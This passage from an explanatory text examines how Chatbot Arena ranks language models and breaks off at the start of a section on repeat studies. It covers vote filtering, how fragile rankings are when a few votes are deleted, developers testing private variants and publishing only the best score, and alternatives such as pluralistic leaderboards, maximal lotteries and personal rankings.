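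Voters on Arena choose the prompts, whereas in most experiments the researchers choose the items. Arena's software randomly picks two models to reply, hides their names until the visitor votes, and picks again for the next vote, even within the same chat. Because the models are picked at random, hard prompts and strict voters should affect all of them about equally in the long run.

The models don't all have the same chance of appearing. Chiang and colleagues designed an algorithm that favored pairs whose outcome was still uncertain. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance is now "typically uniform", with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience. The April 2026 version gives the example of showing new and leading models more often. Arena compensates by giving less weight to votes on frequent matchups. According to Arena's *Leaderboard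 Changelog*, the weighting scheme it adopted in July 2025 widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

Arena also discards some votes before it calculates scores. Jung and colleagues found a question about the number of r's in "strawberry" 205 times in three months of data. Arena now limits the votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It also removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's name (less than 4 percent), and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. A different set of filters could give a slightly different ranking. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the ranks hardly changed, although it warned that scores based on few votes might shift more.

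In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from its direct chats, where people talk with a single model. In 10 percent of these chats, the software switches to a comparison between two models. Voters in these comparisons favored the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking with. To keep these biases out of the scores, Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model that estimate the effect of each one. This works well if each bias helps every model by about the same amount.

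A model can enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, though it usually has more by then. If 1,000 votes come from close contests without ties, the 95 percent interval extends about 22 points in each direction, which is wide compared with the gaps between the top models.

### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking. Their test has four steps:

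1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and note the gap between two models' scores.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap would change without it.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit such as 1 percent of the data.
4. Fit the model again to the remaining votes and check whether the order has reversed.

The second step avoids refitting the ranking for every possible pair of votes, which would be impractical because 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs. It uses calculus to estimate the effect of each vote separately, then adds up the effects. These estimates are approximate, but the last step uses an exact fit, so every reversal that the researchers report is real. The method can still miss reversals, because several votes may matter together when none seems important alone. Failing to find a reversal therefore doesn't prove that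 the ranking is robust.

Surprising votes have the most influence. If a model is predicted to beat a weak opponent 95 percent of the time, a win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so a loss affects the model's score about 19 times as much.

Both of the decisive Arena votes were surprises of this kind. Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and the second-place version had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (The paper is inconsistent about which version came first, but deleting a model's losses can only raise it, so the version with the losses must have been second.) One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a résumé. When the researchers showed the replies to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's reply in both cases.

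Huang and colleagues suggest that such votes are outliers, but they may not be mistakes, since even a model that wins 95 percent of the time sometimes loses. The leader probably had some odd losses too, and deleting those would have increased its lead. The test deliberately deletes votes on one side only, so it measures the worst case and doesn't show which votes should count.

The table shows how many deletions changed the top model in each dataset.

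| Data | Judges | Votes deleted | Total votes | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | Visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | Visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
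| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Further down the Chatbot Arena ranking, deleting a single vote swapped the tenth and eleventh models. First place was easier to change with human votes than with automated ones on Chatbot Arena, but harder on MT-bench, so the study gives no reason to think either kind of judge produces more stable rankings.

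The two GPT-4 versions in the Arena data date from late 2023 and early 2024. The dataset predates the 2025 filters and contains less than 1 percent of the votes Arena had by November 2026. The result therefore doesn't show that two votes could change today's leader.

### What a confidence interval already shows

Suppose model A has 5,010 wins and 4,990 losses against model B. Deleting 21 of A's wins, or 0.21 percent of the votes, puts B ahead by 4,990 to 4,989. But the original votes didn't justify calling A better. A won 50.1 percent of them, with a 95 percent interval from 49.1 to 51.1 percent, which includes a tie.

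The two-vote result seems to be a case like this. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1 percent of the votes, and the leader on Chatbot Arena changed in 23 of 100 trials. Such a deletion typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to change that often, its lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, whereas a statistically significant lead is about 2. The two versions of GPT-4 were so nearly tied that two votes could decide which came first. In the other datasets, random deletion never changed the leader.

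A statistically significant lead can look fragile when there are many votes. In 10,000 votes between two models, the smallest significant lead is about 196 votes, so reversing it takes 197 deletions, or 2 percent of the data. In a million votes, the smallest significant lead is about 1,960, and reversing it takes deleting only 0.2 percent of the data. Huang and colleagues call a ranking robust if they can't change it by deleting 1 percent of the votes. A result from a large platform can therefore fail this test while an equally sound result from a small study passes.

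Huang and colleagues answer that rankings based on intervals can change too. On Arena, a model's best possible rank depends on how many other models have intervals entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Deleting 29 votes from the Chatbot Arena data changed which models shared first place. On WebDev Arena, deleting 160 votes (1.5 percent) moved a model from sole first place to a tie for first.

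This shows that the fragility doesn't come only from ignoring uncertainty. But the changes are smaller than a change of leader. On Chatbot Arena, another model joined the top group, which happens as soon as two intervals that were barely separate begin to overlap. Some models will be close to any cutoff. A reader who looks at the scores and intervals instead of the ranks would hardly notice the difference.

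Their better argument is that confidence intervals usually treat votes as independent, while real votes often come from the same people or the same kinds of people. Suppose A beats B by 5,098 votes to 4,902, which is just significant, and one enthusiast cast 200 of A's votes. Without that person, B would lead. An ordinary interval doesn't reveal this, while the deletion test at least shows that about 200 votes could decide the result and identifies the most influential ones. Deleting all of a voter's votes together would be an even better check, but it requires an identifier for each voter.

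### Why MT-bench was harder to change

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, and most of its 58 human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think good questions and expert judges probably explain why its ranking took so many more deletions to change. They recommend that public arenas filter out uninformative prompts and ask voters how confident they are.

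The comparison can't establish this, because MT-bench includes only six models. Its 3,355 human votes are spread over 15 possible pairs, or about 220 per pair. The Chatbot Arena data include at least 45 models, which make at least 990 pairs, with an average of at most about 58 votes each. With more models, it's also more likely that two of the best are nearly equal. When the researchers left out every vote involving Arena's second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader, instead of 2. When they left out the second to fifth models, they had to delete 63.

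Sports results also suggest that the number and closeness of competitors matter. Huang and colleagues ranked 50 basketball teams from 109,892 NBA games, and deleting 17 games, or 0.015 percent, changed the top team. That ranking is about as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, although a basketball score doesn't depend on anyone's taste or attention. Changing the top player in a ranking of ten tennis players required deleting 6 of 278 matches, or 2.2 percent, which is close to the figure for MT-bench. To find out what expertise adds, researchers would need to have experts and ordinary visitors judge the same replies.

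### When some votes are random

Careless voters are a more realistic threat to a ranking than someone deleting the exact votes that would change it. Huang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced 10 percent of votes with random ones, and two models moved by up to five ranks.

Random votes pull every result toward a tie. If A would win 60 percent of sincere votes and 10 percent of all votes are coin flips, A wins 59 percent. On Arena's scale, its lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. If random votes are spread evenly over the models, all the leads shrink similarly and the order should stay the same, apart from chance. Random votes do more damage when some models get more of them than others, or when the models are so close that a little noise can reorder them.

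In November 2026, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena, so five places amounted to about 12 points. A model with a 12-point lead wins only about 52 of 100 votes against the lower-ranked model. Most users would never notice that difference in quality, even though a move of five ranks looks large in a list.

Huang and colleagues also note that rankings based on public votes are open to deliberate manipulation.

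### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer can gain an advantage without interfering with any votes. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200, and tests them all on Arena, where each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. By luck, some variants will score above 1,200 and others below. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will average about 1,215.

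The inflation is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends on how many variants the company tests. For ten variants, that number is 1.54, which is the average largest value in ten random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

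Fifteen points is more than twice the first-place model's lead in Arena's text ranking in November 2026. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it is calculated as if the company had tested only the published variant.

In practice the variants differ, so part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring one is real. Suppose the ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The best score will then be about 22 points above the variants' average, of which 11 points are real and 11 are luck. Only the real part will last as voters keep judging the model.

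### The evidence of private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much of this happened on Arena. They combined several sources covering about two million comparisons and 243 models. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena also has a stake, since it earns money from developers whose models it ranks.

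To check whether luck alone could change a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. In its published reply, Arena correctly said that the intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary statistical noise. Each interval extends about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11, so two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points. But the concern remains, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

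Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant. Cohere's own tests had ranked both among the best candidates, so Cohere could have used Arena's votes to choose which one to release.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results. A summary says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

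The three figures assume different amounts of variation in the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27. Arena's figure implies about 5, which is reasonable for measurement error after 3,000 votes. Error alone could hardly produce a standard deviation of 27 or 65, so most of a 50- or 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between variants, and Arena is right that the large figures exaggerate the effect of luck.

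Arena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defense of private testing, but a weaker defense of publishing only some of the results. A company that tests 27 variants has more chances to learn what Arena's voters like than a company that enters a single model. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that the first company's model may then rank higher even if the second company's models are better on average.

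### Unequal access to votes and prompts

The number of times a model appears also affects how much its developer learns. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of Arena's comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka took part in more than 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Showing some models more often needn't bias the scores if the comparisons are suitably weighted, but those models have narrower intervals, and their developers see more prompts.

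Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. Models with downloadable weights received 29.7 percent, and models under fully open-source licenses received 8.9 percent. Arena objected to a similar figure for fully open-source models because it left out well-known downloadable models such as Llama, and said that open models made up 40.9 percent. The estimates largely agree once the categories match, since Singh and colleagues' shares for downloadable and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent.

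To see what a developer could do with this data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples coming from Arena. They tested each against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent to 42.7 percent and 49.9 percent as the share of Arena data increased. The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data improved the model's performance on Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

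Arena pointed out that this test used an automated judge and a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show that a model's Arena score would improve as much. Some improvement is still plausible, because prompts repeat from month to month. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts would already have seen some of the next month's.

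Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80 percent of proprietary models, 88 percent of those with downloadable weights and 89 percent of the fully open-source ones. The difference between these groups is modest, but retirement can distort scores if voters' prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent. A retired model that was good at Russian would have a score based mostly on English prompts, so the ranking would understate how well it would do now. The researchers simulated such a change with four invented models and two kinds of task, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The win rates were also invented, so the simulation can't show how much retirement affected the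 real ranking.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy and said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. A post from that month by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, mentions "preview testing" of developers' latest models. But in its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from 2025 then stated it explicitly.

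Arena had already revised its rules once that spring because of Llama 4. Meta had first entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version is different, Arena removes the score.

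The table compares the five recommendations by Singh and colleagues with the rules in force in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | The developer gets private variants' results, and the ranking includes only models that are public or about to be |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Developers may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
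| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Retirement depends on availability, newer versions, price and score |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena has kept a public list since June 2025 |

Arena adopted the last recommendation in full but still lets developers keep the scores of their unsuccessful variants private. Developers can't be selective in this way with models that are already public, because once Arena starts testing one, they can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

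Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. But the lucky early votes may still count toward the score. If they do, and a third of a model's votes come from the private test, about 5 of the 15 points of inflation remain.

A cleaner solution would be to use the private votes only to choose the variant and calculate its public score from new votes alone. Arena can do this. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from July 1 onward, though the changelog doesn't explain why. Likewise, if the library tries ten sets of instructions for its chatbot and keeps the one visitors like best, it should ask for new votes on that set before reporting how good it is.

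## Combining preferences that conflict

New votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but they can't resolve a disagreement among the voters. If 60 percent of the library's visitors want short answers and 40 percent want detailed ones, ranking the briefer chatbot first will serve the 40 percent badly, however many votes the library collects.

### One scale for everybody

A Bradley-Terry ranking assumes that everyone judges language models on the same scale of quality. When two people choose differently, it treats the disagreement as random noise rather than a difference in what they want, so it predicts the same probabilities for every voter.

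Suppose the library compares three chatbots, A, B and C, and has three equally large groups of visitors with firm preferences. Students like A best, then B, then C. Parents prefer B, then C, then A, and retirees prefer C, then A, then B. Two thirds of visitors therefore prefer A to B (students and retirees), two thirds prefer B to C (students and parents), and two thirds prefer C to A (parents and retirees). These majorities form a *cycle* in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

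Each of the three chatbots wins 67 percent of its votes against one rival and 33 percent against the other, so all three get the same Bradley-Terry score. Equal scores predict an even split in every contest, even though each contest splits 67 to 33 and every visitor has a preference.

If the groups differ in size, the scores differ too, but the winner depends on who happens to visit. The table shows each chatbot's share of wins when every pair is compared equally often. In that case, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the chatbots by that share.

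| Students (A, B, C) | Parents (B, C, A) | Retirees (C, A, B) | A wins | B wins | C wins | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% | B |
| 40% | 25% | 35% | 57.5% | 45% | 47.5% | A |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 47.5% | 57.5% | C |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row, so in every row a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

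### Votes in 116 languages

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, an analysis from May 2026, argues that Arena's voters disagree enough to make a single ranking a poor guide. It covers 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties across 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages.

Part of the argument is that most votes cancel out. If 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, the 40 votes for B offset 40 of the votes for A, so 80 of the 100 votes cancel. The paper's abstract puts the share at "nearly two-thirds" and its text at 72.28 percent, without explaining the difference. Neither figure is evidence of conflicting groups. If everyone judged on a single scale and one model led another by 100 points, it would win 64 percent of their contests, and 72 percent of the votes would still cancel.

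The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. On Arena's site, 50 points separated first place from fiftieth, which the paper reports as a win probability of 0.53. The formula in its methods section gives 0.57, and about 2,200 independent votes are enough to detect even a 53 percent preference. In the data the researchers analyzed, the gap was 268 points, or a win probability of 0.82.

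The researchers sorted the votes by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking to each group with at least 50 votes. According to the abstract, scores spread two orders of magnitude more widely within language groups than in the overall ranking. The researchers interpret this as agreement among speakers of the same language, because a model that nearly all German speakers prefer will win nearly all its contests in German and get a very high score. Some models also ranked differently across groups. Grok 4 was third overall but last of the 52 models in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

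A wide spread can also come from too few votes. In a group with 50 votes, the 52 models appear 100 times, or about twice each. Even if every vote were a coin flip, a model with two votes would win both a quarter of the time, and no finite Bradley-Terry score is high enough to fit a perfect record. Likewise, a model can come last because it lost one or two votes.

Some of these rankings rest on little evidence. In the paper's example, voters on Italian creative-writing prompts preferred a version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to a model from Amazon. Voters never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the fitted ranking still put all four in order.

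One could check for this problem by fitting rankings to random groups with the same numbers of votes as the language groups. The paper's charts include random groups, whose scores spread much less, but the paper doesn't report how many votes those groups had. If they had thousands of votes and many language groups had only a hundred, the random groups' scores would spread less even if language made no difference.

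The researchers also tested each ranking's predictions on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores can fit 50 votes almost perfectly and still predict new votes poorly. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that people within each language group agree as strongly as the researchers claim. The groups may well differ from one another, if only because some models write better Polish or Arabic than others.

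### Five rankings instead of one

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes replacing the overall ranking with a *portfolio*, a small set of rankings that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the model the voter chose at least a certain probability of winning, such as 65 percent. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. To build one, the researchers start with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most remaining votes until they reach a target. Five rankings covered more than 96 percent of the votes, compared with 21 percent for the overall ranking.

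Five meaningless rankings could do just as well if each listed the models in random order, with gaps so wide that every contest looked nearly certain. Each ranking would cover about half of the votes by chance, and the five together would cover about 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other, because one of them would always favor the winner.

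At the 65 percent threshold, the five rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch prompts calling for creativity, Japanese math prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts calling for specialist knowledge. None came from English prompts, although English is the most common language in the data. It seems much more likely that small groups produced extreme scores than that Arena's English-speaking voters share these groups' tastes.

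To use a portfolio, a person also has to know which ranking to follow before seeing the answers. A fair test would assign each voter a ranking in advance, for example by language, and then measure how well that ranking predicts new votes.

### Pluralistic leaderboards

A different proposal keeps one list but reserves places near the top for models that a large minority prefers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains the need for this with two invented populations that rank six models, A to F. In the first, 60 percent of people rank the models from A down to F, and 40 percent rank them from F down to A. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different order, chosen so that every pair of models splits 60 to 40 in the same direction as in the first population.

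Both populations produce the same pairwise votes, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks A, B and C highest in both. In the population with ten groups, everyone's favorite is among those three. In the population with two camps, those three are the least favorite models of 40 percent of people. To distinguish the two populations, researchers need several votes from the same person rather than single votes from different people.

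Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from the theory of committee elections. A top *k* is *locally stable* if, for every model outside it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k* models on the list. For a top three, the limit is 33 percent. In the population with two camps, a top three of A, B and C fails because 40 percent prefer F to all three. A list of A, B and F passes because it includes everyone's favorite. The standard is lenient for short lists. A top two of A and B also passes, since the limit is then 50 percent, even though the smaller camp likes neither model.

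In outline, their method builds a list like this:

1. Draw a sample of users and ask each of them to compare several pairs of models.
2. Choose one or more models that suit many of these users.
3. Set aside the users whom the chosen models serve well.
4. Choose the next models for the users who remain, and repeat.

The researchers prove that the method always comes within a constant factor of local stability, but the factor is too large to be much use. For a single list of *k* models, it is about 16, so up to 16/*k* of users could prefer some outside model to the whole list. For a top ten, that limit is 160 percent of users, so it rules out nothing. For a complete ranking, the factor is about 64, so the guarantee rules out nothing for the top 64 places.

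The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 models and the 20 largest categories of Arena prompts, fitted a ranking to each category, and simulated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. The method's lists were locally stable at every length. The ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking was also locally stable except for its top four and top five, and it had no exceptions when the simulated users varied the most. For this population, at least, the existing kind of leaderboard leaves few large groups unrepresented.

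The method needs more comparisons from each voter than Arena usually gets. One simulated ranking took 39,080 users with a median of 24 comparisons each, and a version without a proven guarantee took 74,150 users with a median of five. The software also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers, so nobody can run the method on Arena's existing votes. The method also assumes that a person who prefers A to B will choose A every time.

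The result is easy to misread because it looks like any other leaderboard. On the list of A, B and F, F is in third place, but it would lose to C, which isn't on the list, by 60 votes to 40. Readers would need to know that F is third because it serves people whom A and B don't, not because it is the third-best model.

### Maximal lotteries

When there is a cycle, a majority would prefer some other model to any single winner. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by giving each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this old idea from voting theory to language models.

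With the library's three equal groups, the answer is to draw each chatbot a third of the time. Against A, the drawn chatbot is equally likely to be A itself (an even contest), B (which wins 33 percent of the time) or C (which wins 67 percent). Its average win rate is 50 percent, and the same holds against B and C.

With 40 percent students, 35 percent parents and 25 percent retirees, the maximal lottery picks A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. Against B, for example, this mix wins 0.5 × 65 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 25, or 50 percent of votes. The Bradley-Terry ranking put B first for these visitors, but the lottery gives it the smallest share. B has a high average because it beats C by a wide margin, but it loses to A.

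If one model beats every other, the lottery always picks it. When a developer enters an identical copy of a model, the two share the original's probability, and the other models' probabilities don't change.

However, small changes in the makeup of the population can change the mix a lot. If the parents fall to 25 percent and the retirees rise to 35 percent, the lottery goes from 50 percent A and 30 percent C to 30 percent A and 50 percent C. A mix that does well on average can also do badly with a minority.

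Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose *robust lotteries*, which choose the mix whose worst result across groups is as good as possible. Suppose 70 percent of the library's visitors write in English, and 70 percent of those prefer A to B. The other 30 percent write in Spanish, and only 20 percent of them prefer A. A wins 55 percent of votes overall, so the ordinary lottery always picks A. Among Spanish speakers, however, A wins only 20 percent of votes against B. The robust lottery picks A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent. Its lowest win rate is 38 percent, which occurs against B among Spanish speakers and against A among English speakers.

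The drawback of that protection is that the mix now loses to A overall, 47 percent to 53, and gives most English speakers the chatbot they like less. If the library can see which language a visitor is writing in, it would do better to give English speakers A and Spanish speakers B. A robust lottery makes more sense when nobody knows which group a user belongs to or how large the groups will be.

The researchers tried the method on 37,109 Arena votes in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means no other model beat it in the combined votes and there was no cycle at the top. The most cautious robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

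Unlike the portfolio study, this one tested its results on votes that the researchers had held back. As they made the lottery more cautious, its win rate rose in the languages where it had done worst and fell modestly where it had done best. This is better evidence that preferences differ by language. But some of the improvement may come from relying less on noisy data, because the gap between the results on the votes used to build the lottery and on the held-back votes also shrank, from about 6 points to 2.

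Their examples of individual reversals are weaker evidence. English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini. But that comparison had only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. If opinion were evenly split in all four languages, English would differ from all three others by chance about one time in eight, and this pair was the most extreme of 253.

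An ordinary maximal lottery needs only pairwise votes. A robust one also needs a group label on each vote and enough votes on each pair within each group. Khalaf and colleagues had to reduce Arena's 53 models to 23 to get enough votes. Neither kind of lottery gives a full ranking, so a developer whose model has a probability of zero can't tell whether it narrowly missed being included or came last.

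### A ranking for each person

A platform could also rank the models separately for each user instead of combining everyone's votes. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking* for the 115 of 13,383 users in an early Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. They then compared each user's ranking of the 20 models with the overall ranking. The average correlation (where 0 means no relationship) was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

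But a ranking based on one person's votes is mostly noise. These users wrote an average of 59 different prompts, and with 59 votes, each of 20 models appears about six times. Suppose all 115 people had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A personal ranking from 59 votes would then have a correlation of about 0.6 with the true ranking, and one from 25 votes about 0.43. The 15-point spread is invented, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.43 could arise with little or no difference in taste.

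The 0.04 is even harder to attribute to taste, because it comes from the same people's votes as the 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it's more likely that the model's scores are unstable with so few votes, as in the small language groups. The paper doesn't report a label-shuffling check, which would redistribute the votes among the users at random and could show how much of the divergence is due to chance.

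The researchers also tried to predict a person's ranking from the topics and writing style of their prompts. This reduced the error by 35 percent for Elo and 12 percent for Bradley-Terry, compared with guessing the average ranking for everyone. But the test had only 18 people, and the researchers chose the prediction system's design by its performance on those same 18, which makes the results look better than they would on new users.

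A personal ranking would be easy for its owner to read, but it would require a lot of data. Measuring one person's preference between just two models to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 votes. Personal rankings also wouldn't give the public a shared way to compare models, because a model's rank would depend on whose ranking a developer cited.

### What a single ranking costs

People can have different favorites and still lose little by using the same model. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate that loss in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used 115,396 English-language Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji, links and other features, and how much these tastes vary. Accuracy mattered most. Tastes in style varied widely. For example, the average person slightly prefers a response with a table, but an estimated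 42 percent of people prefer one without.

The researchers then simulated users with preferences drawn from these estimates and predicted which responses they would choose. The baseline was always to give everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| What the platform does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' responses for the average user | 54% |
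| Picks the best of ten for this user, knowing their tastes exactly | 65% |
| Picks the best of ten for this user, after learning from 40 choices | 60% |
| Chooses a model before seeing any response, using the prompt and 40 choices | 54% |
| Gives each user one model for everything, knowing their tastes exactly | 55% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user likes | 68% |

The most useful result for judging leaderboards is that giving each user their own best model would win only 55 percent of votes against the best model for the average user, even though that model was the wrong choice for 53 percent of people. A 55 percent win rate equals a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. When users' tastes are learned from 40 choices instead of known exactly, the win rate falls to 53 percent.

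Larger gains come from adapting the response. When the platform knew the user's tastes, choosing among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about two thirds of the benefit of choosing among ten models. Telling Gemini what the user likes did about as well as choosing among ten models, but this result depends on users valuing the links Gemini added. If they placed no value on links, the win rate would be 61 percent instead of 68, and some of the links may not work.

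These are predictions about invented users, and no real person judged the personalized responses. Fradkin and colleagues also can't tell from the votes whether a taste lasts. Someone who wants a table today may not want one tomorrow, and if much of the variation is temporary, learning from past choices will be worth less than they estimate. On the other hand, their data are all in English, so their estimate leaves out any benefit from giving people different models in different languages.

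On this evidence, one overall ranking is a reasonable default. It needs only one vote from each person, and each score draws on more data than if the votes were split among many rankings. The scores can be useful even when the assumption of a single scale is false, as long as readers treat them as a summary of how often each model wins with this mix of voters, rather than a prediction of their own preferences. A company serving mainly Polish speakers shouldn't rely on the overall ranking, and neither should one serving mainly older people, since HUMAINE's rankings shifted with age. Arena could help such readers by publishing win rates for each pair of models by language, with the number of votes and a confidence interval.

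The library is choosing between only two chatbots, so the majority's preferences can't form a cycle. It should buy the one that most visitors prefer, unless that chatbot serves some group of them very badly. In that case, it could ask visitors at the start of a chat whether they want a short answer or a detailed one, and pass the reply on to the chatbot.

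## Whether results survive a change of conditions or a repeat study

Suppose the library buys chatbot B because most visitors preferred it. A year later, a library in another city tries to confirm the result and finds that its visitors prefer A. How much this counts against the first study depends on how the second library ran its own.

If the second library got a different result after only rerunning the calculation on the first library's votes, one of the two made a mistake, or the first left a step out of its description. If it showed new visitors the same questions and answers on the same screen, the first result may have been due to chance, or may have depended on something nobody wrote down. If it deliberately changed a condition, such as the tone of the answers, the first result could be correct but not hold under the new condition.

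People also mean different things by "the same result". *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how Cohen and colleagues distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the library's case, the value is B's 64 percent of the votes, the finding is that B is ahead, and the conclusion is that B would serve visitors better. A repeat that gives B 56 percent reproduces the finding but not the value.

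Repeat studies rarely reproduce exact scores, even when no human raters are involved. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared 549 scores, most of them automatic, with attempts to reproduce them under the same conditions. Only 14 percent matched exactly, and 59 percent were worse. If chance were the only cause, about as many scores would have improved as worsened, so some of the original researchers probably reported their luckier runs.

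### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple words, or to use technical language. Raters recruited through Prolific looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

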